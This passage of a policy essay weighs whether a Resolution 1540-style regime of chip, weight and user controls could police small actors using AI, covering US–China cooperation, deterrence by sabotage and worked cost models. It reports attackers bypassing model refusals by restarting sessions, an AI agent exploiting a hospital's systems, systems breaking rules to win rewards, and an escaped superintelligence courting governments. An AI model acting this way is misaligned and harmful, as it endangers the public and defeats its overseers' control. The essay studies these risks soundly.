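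Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, sees a licensing system emerging in practice. When Conner wrote in October, the Trump administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether a company could still share them with foreign governments. Other states could not copy a framework they had not seen, and a measure binding every state would need published rules.

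Users can also get round customer checks by buying access through a reseller. On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers combined automated tools that security professionals had developed for testing defences with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Such a reseller is like a dealer in a port who orders a reactor vessel and sends it on with new papers. Even if the AI company has checked the account holder carefully, it may not know who is using the account.

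Companies that rent out computing power would need to check their customers as well. Kim notes that cloud customers can use the latest AI chips without importing any. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao proposes that cloud companies investigate customers who train large models. Sun bases this proposal on an American export scheme that approves trusted end users in advance. However, a threshold for large training runs would miss most small actors, since altering or running a finished model takes much less computing power.

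### Common safeguards and shared information

If one company or country tightens its controls, an attacker can use another's AI. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from a collection by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common guidelines for deploying AI models, including limits on what the models will produce about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A criminal refused by an American model would then also be refused by a Chinese one.

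Chan also wants the two countries to tell each other about people who have tried to misuse their models. They could share examples of requests and answers, patterns of behaviour, the users' probable aims and, where known, their identities. This would help a company recognise users that a company in the other country had already banned. An emergency channel would let the two governments check whether an attack that seemed to come from one of them actually came from a third party.

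These steps are modest and practical, and they resemble the coordination among exporters' groups more than Resolution 1540. Common safeguards would work best on hosted models, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Sharing information may become harder as attackers change their habits. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify a group by its tools. Payment details and account records might be more useful, though resellers would obscure those too.

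Zheng Lefeng, who replied to Chan in the same collection, argues that any agreement between only two countries would have to expand to include others, because attackers would move to the least regulated system in a third country.

Checks on users also depend on governments agreeing about who is dangerous. Kim explains that officials reviewing an ordinary export application look at the item, its destination, its stated use and its user. With AI, the item is hard to define, the software can cross a border by email, and the buyer can change its purpose by fine-tuning, so officials must rely more on their opinion of the user. Governments mostly agree about prominent terrorist groups but not about many other people, and their opinions often reflect foreign policy. A country whose university cannot get a licence may conclude that the exporting government regards the whole country as a rival. Kim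 fears that a measure against non-state actors could gradually become one against states. China and Pakistan already make similar complaints about the export controls under Resolution 1540.

### Limits on publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights amounts to exporting them to everyone at once, and no one can recall them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be much more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. They propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

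Xiao would let developers release models more gradually. Before publishing a model, a developer would have outsiders, such as biosecurity specialists, test how a person without expertise might misuse it. The developer could then give access first to researchers and then to a limited group of users, and hold back the weights until safety research caught up. Xiao does not consider closed models an ideal alternative, because people can misuse them too and they concentrate power in a few large companies.

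None of this would affect the models that people have already downloaded, some of which are capable enough to be used for crime. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups, apart from the most capable, to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that safeguards on older models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are easy to overcome, and that an attacker can start a new session if a model refuses a request. Loui said that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI little more than the target and a request to find a way in, and the AI found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

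The damage from such attacks does not yet prove that stopping them requires controls on AI. The NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. For these attacks, patching the hospital's software may do more than any rule about model weights. Limits on publishing weights matter more for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

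States have little time to prepare, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, though the lag varies by task. Axios reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months in finding software flaws. When a company discovers that its new closed model has this ability, defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. That is long enough to repair a web browser that updates itself, and Anthropic was using such an interval when it shared Mythos with selected organisations. It is much less useful to a water plant. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such plants may run unrepaired software for years or even decades, because they cannot stop operating or the supplier has gone out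 of business. Half a year is also very little time to stockpile protective equipment against a new disease.

A ban on publishing models could lengthen the delay, since anyone who wanted an unrestricted system would have to steal a model or train one. Chip controls would make training harder. The two measures therefore depend on each other, and more efficient training methods would gradually weaken both.

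The ban would also need almost all countries with capable developers to take part. If one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model, every small actor in the world can get it and keep it permanently. A single gap would therefore be much more harmful for AI than for the goods that Resolution 1540 covers, since a smuggler who uses a port with no trans-shipment law still has to move each cargo separately. However, fewer countries could cause such a gap for AI.

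### Why nuclear methods do not simply carry over

Zheng argues that nuclear non-proliferation succeeded because governments tightly controlled the essential materials and accepted a duty to regulate companies and people within their jurisdiction, and because the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. In Zheng's view, governments cannot simply transfer these methods to AI, which is cheap to use and easy to copy. Models, data and computing power are already spread across commerce and civilian life, often beyond effective state oversight. Police who are used to following materials, money and the members of an organisation may find little to follow when one person downloads a program. Zheng therefore advises governments to agree on preventing the most catastrophic uses of AI rather than try to deny anyone the whole technology.

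Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories are harder for inspectors to find than nuclear plants, which are large and distinctive. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon still thinks useful steps are possible, such as screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA, and supports Chan's proposals, but doubts that they will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

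Hendrycks and colleagues reply that training a frontier model still requires an enormous concentration of chips, and that satellites can easily detect an undeclared data centre. This is a good answer for the training that large developers do. But a few servers in an office may be enough to run a model that somebody else has trained, and they look like any other servers. O'Hanlon's objection therefore still applies to most of what a small actor would do.

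Hatz finds other objections in the literature: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, private organisations do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The biological part of Resolution 1540 is probably a better guide for AI than the nuclear part, because pathogens, like model weights, are easy to multiply and widely held. States have also recorded the fewest measures on the biological part. A similar duty for AI would probably be at least as hard to carry out, since a file is easier to copy than a pathogen.

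### Countries that do not build frontier models

Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, worries that if governments concentrate on such controls, they may hurt developing countries by holding back legitimate research, widening the technological gap and making it harder for newcomers to enter the industry. Yet many of these countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted crime and disinformation, and have fewer people who can investigate them. Qi wants governments to restrict only clearly defined, high-risk uses, and the United States and China to help other countries build their own capacity.

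The programme of Hendrycks and colleagues shows why this worry is reasonable. Its "rogue actors" include small pariah states as well as terrorists, and its licensing system for chips gives exporting countries a say in who may build a large data centre. Hatz reports the criticism that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has. Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal in which participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Participants would get something in return for restraint, but a country that declined to join might see the proposal as pressure.

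These countries would still have a role, because an attacker can use their territory. A gang in one country could download a model published in a second and run it on rented servers in a third. The third country may have no AI developers, but it could require its data centres to identify customers and to act when a foreign victim reports an attack. It would need a law, a few trained investigators and an office that answers such reports at any hour. Resolution 1540's record suggests that states would pass the law more readily than they would fund the investigators.

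The burden on poor countries would depend on which models governments chose to control. A rule that covered only the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills would leave a hospital in a poor country free to download and adapt almost any other model. A rule based on a low threshold for computing power would restrict many more models, including some the hospital might want to use.

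## How much state policing would reduce a restricted defender's task

If every state controlled chips, model weights and users as well as it could, a restricted defender would face fewer small actors, and most of those that remained would have weaker AI. But the controls would not affect rival governments' own unrestricted systems.

### The premise about rival states

The proposal's argument is that if states police small actors, only a few small actors will remain for the defender to face. That follows only if something also restrains peer rivals. This could be deterrence, a separate agreement, or a rival's decision to restrict its own systems because it fears them.

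In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats small actors and powerful ones as different problems. He calls the first "easy nukes", where a technology is so destructive and easy to use that at least one of the many people able to use it will do so. The second is "safe first strike", where powerful actors have ordinary reasons to cause mass destruction, such as the fear that the other side will attack first. Better policing of individuals helps with easy nukes but not with a first strike, because no police force stands above governments, which have to restrain one another.

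A separate agreement could cover the rival's systems. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, calls this "largely symbolic" but takes it as evidence that competitors can agree about unacceptable risks. But the Lima agreement covers only one use of AI and would not stop either country from using an unrestricted system to break into the other's power grid.

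A government might also limit its own AI out of self-interest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state that races to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could lose control of it, and that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. But limits that a state adopts for fear of accidents mainly protect its own operators. The state could forbid a system to redesign itself and still let its hackers use that system to attack foreign hospitals.

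Rivals may need to reach some understanding before they can police small actors together. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. If AI follows that pattern, an agreement to police small actors would result from stability between the United States and China, and could not be relied on to produce it.

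### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would see a rival's progress toward superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate others or lose control of it. The threatened state could sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since each side can do this to the other, neither should dare to try building superintelligence.

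Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why they think sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Strong states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the deliberate corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

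The most damaging published objection is that the threat of sabotage adds little penalty for pursuing a programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state which halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is essentially what it would have lost to the sabotage. A nuclear threat is different because a country that backs down keeps its cities.

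Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. If other states threaten the most severe response to the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. And if it refuses all inspection and negotiation, other governments learn what it intends and can justify stronger measures. They add that in practice no state would persist against such a response.

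The reply shows that sabotage could slow a rival and change its methods. That is not enough for a restricted defender, which will still have to face the unrestricted system later. The prediction that no state would persist is plausible for a cautious government, but much less plausible for one that believes its survival depends on winning.

Other critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubt that states could see enough to act in time. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without their scheme. They propose inspections and chips that report their location.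 These would help, but rivals would have to agree to them, so deterrence would depend partly on the cooperation it was meant to replace.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that retaliation would be less reliable than with nuclear weapons and that attacks would be harder to trace. But MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before the dangerous system exists, and sabotage can stop a project even if its owner doesn't know who did it. There is still a danger that the owner will blame the wrong country.

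It is uncertain whether either superpower would strike at all. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They allow for an exception if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the deterrent works only if leaders already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary.

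Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would fill only part of the gap in the proposal. It is meant to prevent a bid for dominance through superintelligence, but a rival can do a great deal of damage with lesser systems, which ordinary deterrence has to deal with. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. The nuclear threat is credible only against the worst attacks. A state that steals data or disrupts one port can expect a much weaker response, so a defender has to stop such operations itself.

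Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather make countries harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from both a rival's hackers and a criminal gang, whereas sabotaging a foreign data centre does not protect the company from the gang.

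### A worked example

These figures are invented to show how the parts of the argument combine. Small actors make 100 attempts a year to do serious harm with AI. The defender stops 95% of them, and each of the five that succeed causes a loss of one unit. The expected loss from a rival state, which is the average of the losses it might cause, weighted by their probability, is 10 units a year.

| Situation | Attempts reaching the defender | Loss from small actors | Loss from the rival | Total |
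|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Controls block 90% of attempts | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Half of the blocked attempts succeed in moving to a lax country | 55 | 2.75 | 10 | 12.75 |

The controls remove 90% of the attempts but only 30% of the total loss, because two-thirds of the loss came from the rival. Perfect controls would still leave a loss of 10. In the last row, 45 of the 90 attempts that the controls would have blocked get through a country with weak rules, in addition to the 10 that the controls missed, which halves the benefit.

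Policing helps a weak defender most, which is encouraging for one that works under restrictions. If the defender stopped only 80% of attempts, the controls would cut the total from 30 to 12. If it stopped 99%, they would cut it only from 11 to 10.1.

Treating all attempts as alike overstates how much the controls help, because licences and identity checks will mostly stop careless people, and those who get past them will tend to be skilled. In the worst case, the ten attackers who evade the controls include all five who would have beaten the defender. The controls would then have stopped only attempts that were going to fail anyway, and the total would stay at 15. The controls could still help the defender's staff, who could examine each attack more carefully if they had ten to check instead of 100.

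Assuming that every successful attempt does one unit of damage understates the benefit of the controls. Suppose one success in a hundred is an engineered epidemic that does 500 units of damage, while the rest still do one. The average success then does about six units of damage, and controls that block 90% of attempts reduce the total from about 40 to about 13. A government that worries mainly about epidemics has much more reason to police small actors than one that worries about extortion.

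The rival's 10 units of expected loss may also change. If China saw a chip licensing system as an attempt to hold it back, and the extra hostility added 4.5 units, that would cancel the whole benefit of the controls. If deterrence halved the rival's share, the total with working controls would be 5.5.

The example can also show how much loss the defender's restrictions add, if we assume that without them it would stop 99% of small actors' attempts and reduce the loss from the rival to 6. With no controls, the restrictions add 8 units of loss a year, half from small actors and half from the rival. Controls that block 90% of attempts shrink the small-actor half to 0.4, but the other 4 units remain. Policing would thus remove most of the small-actor argument for lifting the restrictions, but would not affect the argument based on the rival. A government would have to weigh those 4 units against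 the risk that the unrestricted defender would itself be dangerous, which the example leaves out.

### Where the line between state and small actor fails

The calculation counts small actors and the rival separately. Qi Haotian, who also replied to Chan, thinks this division is too simple because models, cloud services and skilled people move between governments, companies and private users.

Theft is the most direct way for a non-state actor to obtain a leading model. A gang that steals the model's weights still has to find computing power to run it, but no longer depends on what developers choose to publish. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, a measure modelled on Resolution 1540 would hardly apply to the service, which acts with its own government's authority. The weights could still leak from the service to a gang.

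Deterrence by sabotage can also conflict with preventing theft. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because sabotage deters only while the projects remain vulnerable. But an intruder who can corrupt a training run may also be able to copy the model. A developer could reduce the conflict by guarding its weights closely and leaving its buildings exposed to attack, though spies inside the company would still threaten both.

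A state can also use a private group as a proxy by giving hackers an unrestricted model and a list of targets. If it does so secretly, it breaks the counterpart of paragraph 1, but the victim has to prove the connection. If it authorises the hackers openly, they may no longer count as non-state actors. The victim could reasonably argue that the hackers lacked *lawful* authority, because no government can lawfully authorise an attack on a foreign hospital. But the 1540 Committee works by consensus, so the victim would struggle to win that argument there if the sponsoring state or an ally had a seat.

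A government can benefit from criminals without sponsoring them. Its police may ignore a gang that attacks only foreigners, as Western governments have long accused Russia of doing. In January 2022 Russia's security service detained members of the REvil ransomware gang and said it had acted on an American request, which suggests that Russia had lacked the will to act more than the ability. Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires states to pass and enforce laws, but it sets no test for enforcement. A tolerated gang's attacks would therefore appear in official records as unsolved crimes.

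A company that acts without permission poses the opposite problem. A large developer that trained a forbidden model would legally be a non-state actor, but it could have more computing power than most governments. It would be easier to police than a terrorist cell because it has offices, employees and bank accounts. But its government might want the model and grant permission afterwards. The law would then treat the developer's future use of the model as authorised, and other countries that had expected a prosecution would instead face a peer rival's system.

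An AI system might also do harm that no person intended. Rendall and colleagues say some systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they were trained on, and cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluator METR on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. They also quote a warning that an escaped superintelligence could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose and offer to help them. Criminal laws against small actors would do little in such a case, because the developer may have had every licence it needed. Rules on testing and containing the system would matter more.

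### Why small actors still matter

Small-actor attacks still matter. The best argument for reducing them is Bostrom's point that rare motives produce many attacks once enough people have the means. If ten million people can do something terrible and one in a million wants to, there will be about ten attackers, whereas there will probably be none if only a hundred organisations can do it. Controls on dangerous AI are meant to keep the number of capable people small, which is easier than finding out in advance which of them would attack.

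Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Threats do not work well on them. A government has cities, armies and power to lose, so a rival can often deter it. Someone who expects to die in the attack has nothing comparable to lose, and an anonymous hacker may not expect to be identified. A defender has to rely on stopping these opponents' attacks, so fewer attempts directly help.

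How much state policing would help depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Bostrom imagines that a five-person team of modest skill could build a small nuclear device in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, release a disease able to kill billions, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

If attempts are independent, a defender that stops 95% of them has about a 0.6% chance of stopping all 100 in a year. If controls cut the attempts to ten a year, that chance rises to about 60%, but the chance of stopping every attempt over five years is only about 8%. Where even one successful attack is unacceptable, controls on the scale of Resolution 1540 would delay a success but could not give lasting safety.

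Bostrom's own remedy for the extreme case is much harsher. He argues that withstanding such inventions in general would require real-time worldwide surveillance, so that police could intercept almost any forbidden act. Few people would accept this for the risks that AI poses today, and it could drive some people to the violence it was meant to prevent. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, including background checks on laboratory staff and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, so that customers do not need their own machines. These resemble the state controls that the resolution already calls for, and they would work against a terrorist regardless of which AI model designed the pathogen.

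Delaying small actors' access to a dangerous model is useful when defenders are likely to develop protection in the meantime. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a destructive method and closing when protection becomes affordable. Delay is therefore more useful against software flaws, which companies can repair, than against a pathogen for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine.

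The delay can also end before the repairs are finished. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and tries to keep it secret. Colleagues guess why he is being secretive, a careless employee talks, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. Similarly, an AI company that withholds a dangerous model cannot stop others from training one like it. Governments would have to pay for repairs during the delay, which is less dramatic than arresting smugglers and may be harder to fund.

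### Whether a cautious AI can hold off reckless ones

All of this assumes a restricted defender can beat opponents much weaker than itself. Rendall and colleagues list Steven Byrnes, who has written on defending the world against out-of-control AI, among the analysts who warn that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping states or private groups invent biological weapons. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Both may be right, because hiding a submarine and protecting a city from a new disease are different tasks. If attacking takes few enough resources in some field, a defender with a hundred times the attacker's resources may still lose.

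Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the more hopeful view precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could gain similar influence with an analogous strategy. The name comes from a proof that in certain board games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. If the assumption holds, people with aligned AI who start with most of the world's resources should keep most of the influence.

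This helps the proposal against small actors, who have few resources, and neither helps nor hurts it against a peer rival, who has as many as the defender. But Christiano's assumption is about groups that compete for influence. A cell that wants only to destroy does not need to gain influence, and the defender cannot protect a city by copying the cell's plan to attack it.

It also matters whether the defender is free to copy what works. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, saw a "fundamental tension" between an AI competing successfully and being corrigible, which means accepting its user's control and correction. Dai argued that people make mistakes and fail to understand subtle strategies, so an AI that defers to them will inherit those failures, and unaligned systems will be able to exploit them.

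Christiano replied that the user's wishes can be broad. Instead of ordering a corrigible AI to "start a car company", the user could ask it to acquire flexible influence and make sure the user remained in control of it, and let the AI choose how. Wei Dai suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to argue that such an AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples were training methods meant to produce an AI no more capable than its overseer. The AI people finally used, he said, would learn from a still more capable AI, which would know what resources were worth having. Other commenters remained confused about whose considered judgement the AI would follow, and the exchange did not settle the matter.

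A restricted defender is in a worse position than Christiano's AI, which may use any means that its user would approve on reflection. If its developers have removed its knowledge of pathogens, or require a person to approve each step, the defender cannot use some strategies even when its user would want it to. Greater resources can make up for this against a gang, but not against a rival with similar resources, which can also act while the defender waits for approval.

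Wei Dai also considered two alternatives in case strategy-stealing proved too hard. One was to gain a large enough advantage to prevent unaligned AI from arising anywhere, and the other was to coordinate the world's governments to prevent it. A measure modelled on Resolution 1540 would be a limited version of the second, because it would not restrict the governments themselves, against which a restricted defender is weakest.

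## Whether US–China rivalry rules out such an arrangement for AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI models, so an agreement to police small actors could do little without both governments. The rivalry between the two countries makes an agreement harder to reach. The added difficulty depends on how burdensome policing would be for each country and how much each would welcome harm to the other.

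### When policing pays

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to police the small actors on their own territory. Criminals who use one state's models and computers attack targets in both countries, so a state that polices prevents 6 units of harm to itself each year and 6 to its rival. Policing costs the state *c* units a year, including inspectors' wages and any business its companies lose. The numbers are invented.

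Let *w* be the value a state puts on a unit of harm to its rival. A state with *w* = 0 does not care what happens to its rival, while one with *w* = 1 welcomes a unit of harm to its rival as much as it regrets a unit of harm to itself.

A state that polices alone avoids 6 units of harm but also spares its rival 6, which it counts as a loss of 6*w*. It therefore gains from policing alone if 6(1 − *w*) > *c*. If both states police, each avoids 12 units of harm, half of it because of the other's policing, but counts its rival's equal benefit as a loss of 12*w*. Both are therefore better off than with no policing if 12(1 − *w*) > *c*.

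With *c* = 4, policing alone pays if *w* is below 1/3. Each state will then police whatever the other does, and they hardly need an agreement. If *w* is above 2/3, each would rather suffer the attacks than see its rival protected, so no agreement will attract them. Between those limits both would gain from a pact, but each would do better still by cheating. At *w* = 1/2, the results for one state are:

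| | Rival polices | Rival does not police |
|---|---|---|
| State polices | 2 | −1 |
| State does not police | 3 | 0 |

The state is 1 unit better off not policing, whatever its rival does. If both states reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have had if both had policed. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated interaction can solve the problem if each state monitors the other. Suppose each would stop policing for good once it caught the other cheating. A state that cheats then gets 3 units a year instead of 2 until it is caught, and nothing afterwards. If a state values each year's result at 70% of the previous year's, it gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than three years. A more patient state, at 90%, would have to hide it for more than ten. Monitoring can therefore be slow and imperfect, as long as it eventually detects cheating.

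Some cheating would be easy to see. If a Chinese or American company published the weights of a forbidden model, the other government would know the same day. It would take much longer to notice that a rival's police were ignoring a gang, or that its cloud companies had stopped checking their customers.

The cost of policing matters as much as hostility. If *c* rises from 4 to 8, even a state indifferent to its rival will not police alone, and the highest level of hostility at which a pact is possible falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A rule that seriously damages a country's AI companies could therefore fail even between governments on fairly good terms.

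Unequal costs create a different difficulty. Suppose *w* is 1/4 for both states, but policing costs one of them 4 units and the other 8. The lower-cost state will police whether or not the other does. The higher-cost state then gets 4.5 units of benefit without policing, and would net only 1 if it policed too. The lower-cost state cannot credibly threaten to stop, since it would hurt itself by stopping, so it would have to offer the other state something else in return for joining in.

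The value of *w* also varies with the kind of harm. A government might be pleased if criminals stole from its rival's arms manufacturers. It has much less reason to welcome an engineered epidemic in its rival's cities, because the disease would probably spread to its own. On this reasoning, an agreement about biological weapons should be easier to reach than one about hacking.

### How rivalry could defeat an agreement

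Chinese companies have more to lose than American ones from a limit on publishing model weights. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that China releases them this way so that its models will be built into technology at home and abroad. They expect that China would see American pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. The United States is also reluctant to restrict open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American ones for their "geostrategic value".

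Some Americans want the talks to slow China down. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, hopes for safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development somewhat, in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. This gives Chinese officials some reason to suspect that a rule about terrorists is partly intended to constrain China.

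Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into technology reviews or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

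Sharing information about misuse could also help a rival's intelligence services. If an American company warned Beijing that a gang had used its model to attack a Chinese bank, the warning would be useful only if it described the flaw the model had found and how the gang had got past the safeguards. Chinese intelligence officers could learn from both. American officials would also worry about revealing how they had identified the gang.

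The United States and China currently share little, as Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows. Anthropic withheld the model from the public after it found unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that early access expanded to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks run much of the same software as American ones, so giving them access for defence would have protected customers in both countries. But the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

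Disputes about other subjects can also stop cooperation against criminals whom both governments oppose. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. The two countries resumed work on drugs only after their presidents met in California in November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

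Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such policing will be enough unless the major powers share a purpose. He ends his reply to Chan by proposing that China and Taiwan find, within most readers' lifetimes, a formula for coexistence, confederation or commonwealth that both can accept. If AI policing had to wait for that, it would come far too late. But a dispute over Taiwan can interrupt US–China cooperation without ending it. In November 2024, four months after China suspended the arms control talks, the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

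Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, doubt that the recent improvement in relations extends very far. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the trade board the two countries created in May appears to cover "non-sensitive goods" and exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. It calls the new boards "a management device" rather than a strategic settlement. That description is fair, but the two countries don't need a strategic settlement to police small actors if they can keep that work separate from their remaining disputes.

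### Why it might still be possible

Chan argues that the United States and China should cooperate because an AI-assisted attack on a power company or a bank could hurt either country, and because most of the world's computing power for AI is in these two. Chan points out that they have already shared limited information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the same collection, adds that preventing AI-assisted attacks "is not a concession to geopolitical rivals". In the model's terms, both writers think *w* is low for this kind of harm.

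A speech published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy describes the possibility that small groups could gain biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and says that neither the United States nor China would benefit. It also warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by its rival. Both governments therefore have a reason to want fewer such incidents, even those aimed only at the other country.

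Such an arrangement does not require the US and Chinese governments to be on good terms. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, Edelman says the unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua have held for seven years take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

Zheng Lefeng, another of the Chinese contributors, gives a second reason for optimism: the aim would be to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties without limiting what either government builds for itself. Zheng thinks this makes the subject easier than military or economic disputes, because it is mainly technical and does not affect the balance of power. The nuclear powers accepted Resolution 1540 on similar terms.

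Zheng's argument is persuasive about protecting weights from theft, since a developer that guards its models well doesn't fall behind its competitors by doing so. The argument is much weaker for limits on publication. Companies in each country give their models away partly to win users from the other country's companies, so a ban on publishing models would directly affect the competition.

A third reason is that each government could carry out its duties at home. China already requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, mainly to control political content, and could add a check on whether the services give help with weapons. Neither country would have to admit the other's inspectors, but without them neither could verify the other's work very well, which matters if both stand to gain by cheating.

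Qi sets three conditions for successful cooperation. Cooperation should address specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or the design of pathogens, so that the two governments need not agree about political values. It should begin with small steps that get them used to working together, such as adopting similar safeguards on AI answers about chemistry and biology. It should also leave countries free to develop AI for ordinary uses. The first two conditions suit US–China relations because any ambitious agreement would attract opponents in both capitals.

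Other Chinese experts have similarly modest aims. According to the May newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, a way to communicate about incidents and exchanges on how to test models. Cai's list also included cyberattacks, fraud and the protection of critical infrastructure. These experts do not speak for the Chinese government, but their proposals overlap a good deal with Chan's.

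### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a mismatch, because the American delegation consisted of technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion moved from AI risks to politics and trade. Zheng also blames different perceptions of the threat and the change of government in Washington for the lack of substantive results.

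That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement about human control of nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter, the Geneva dialogue produced it. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy was wise, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

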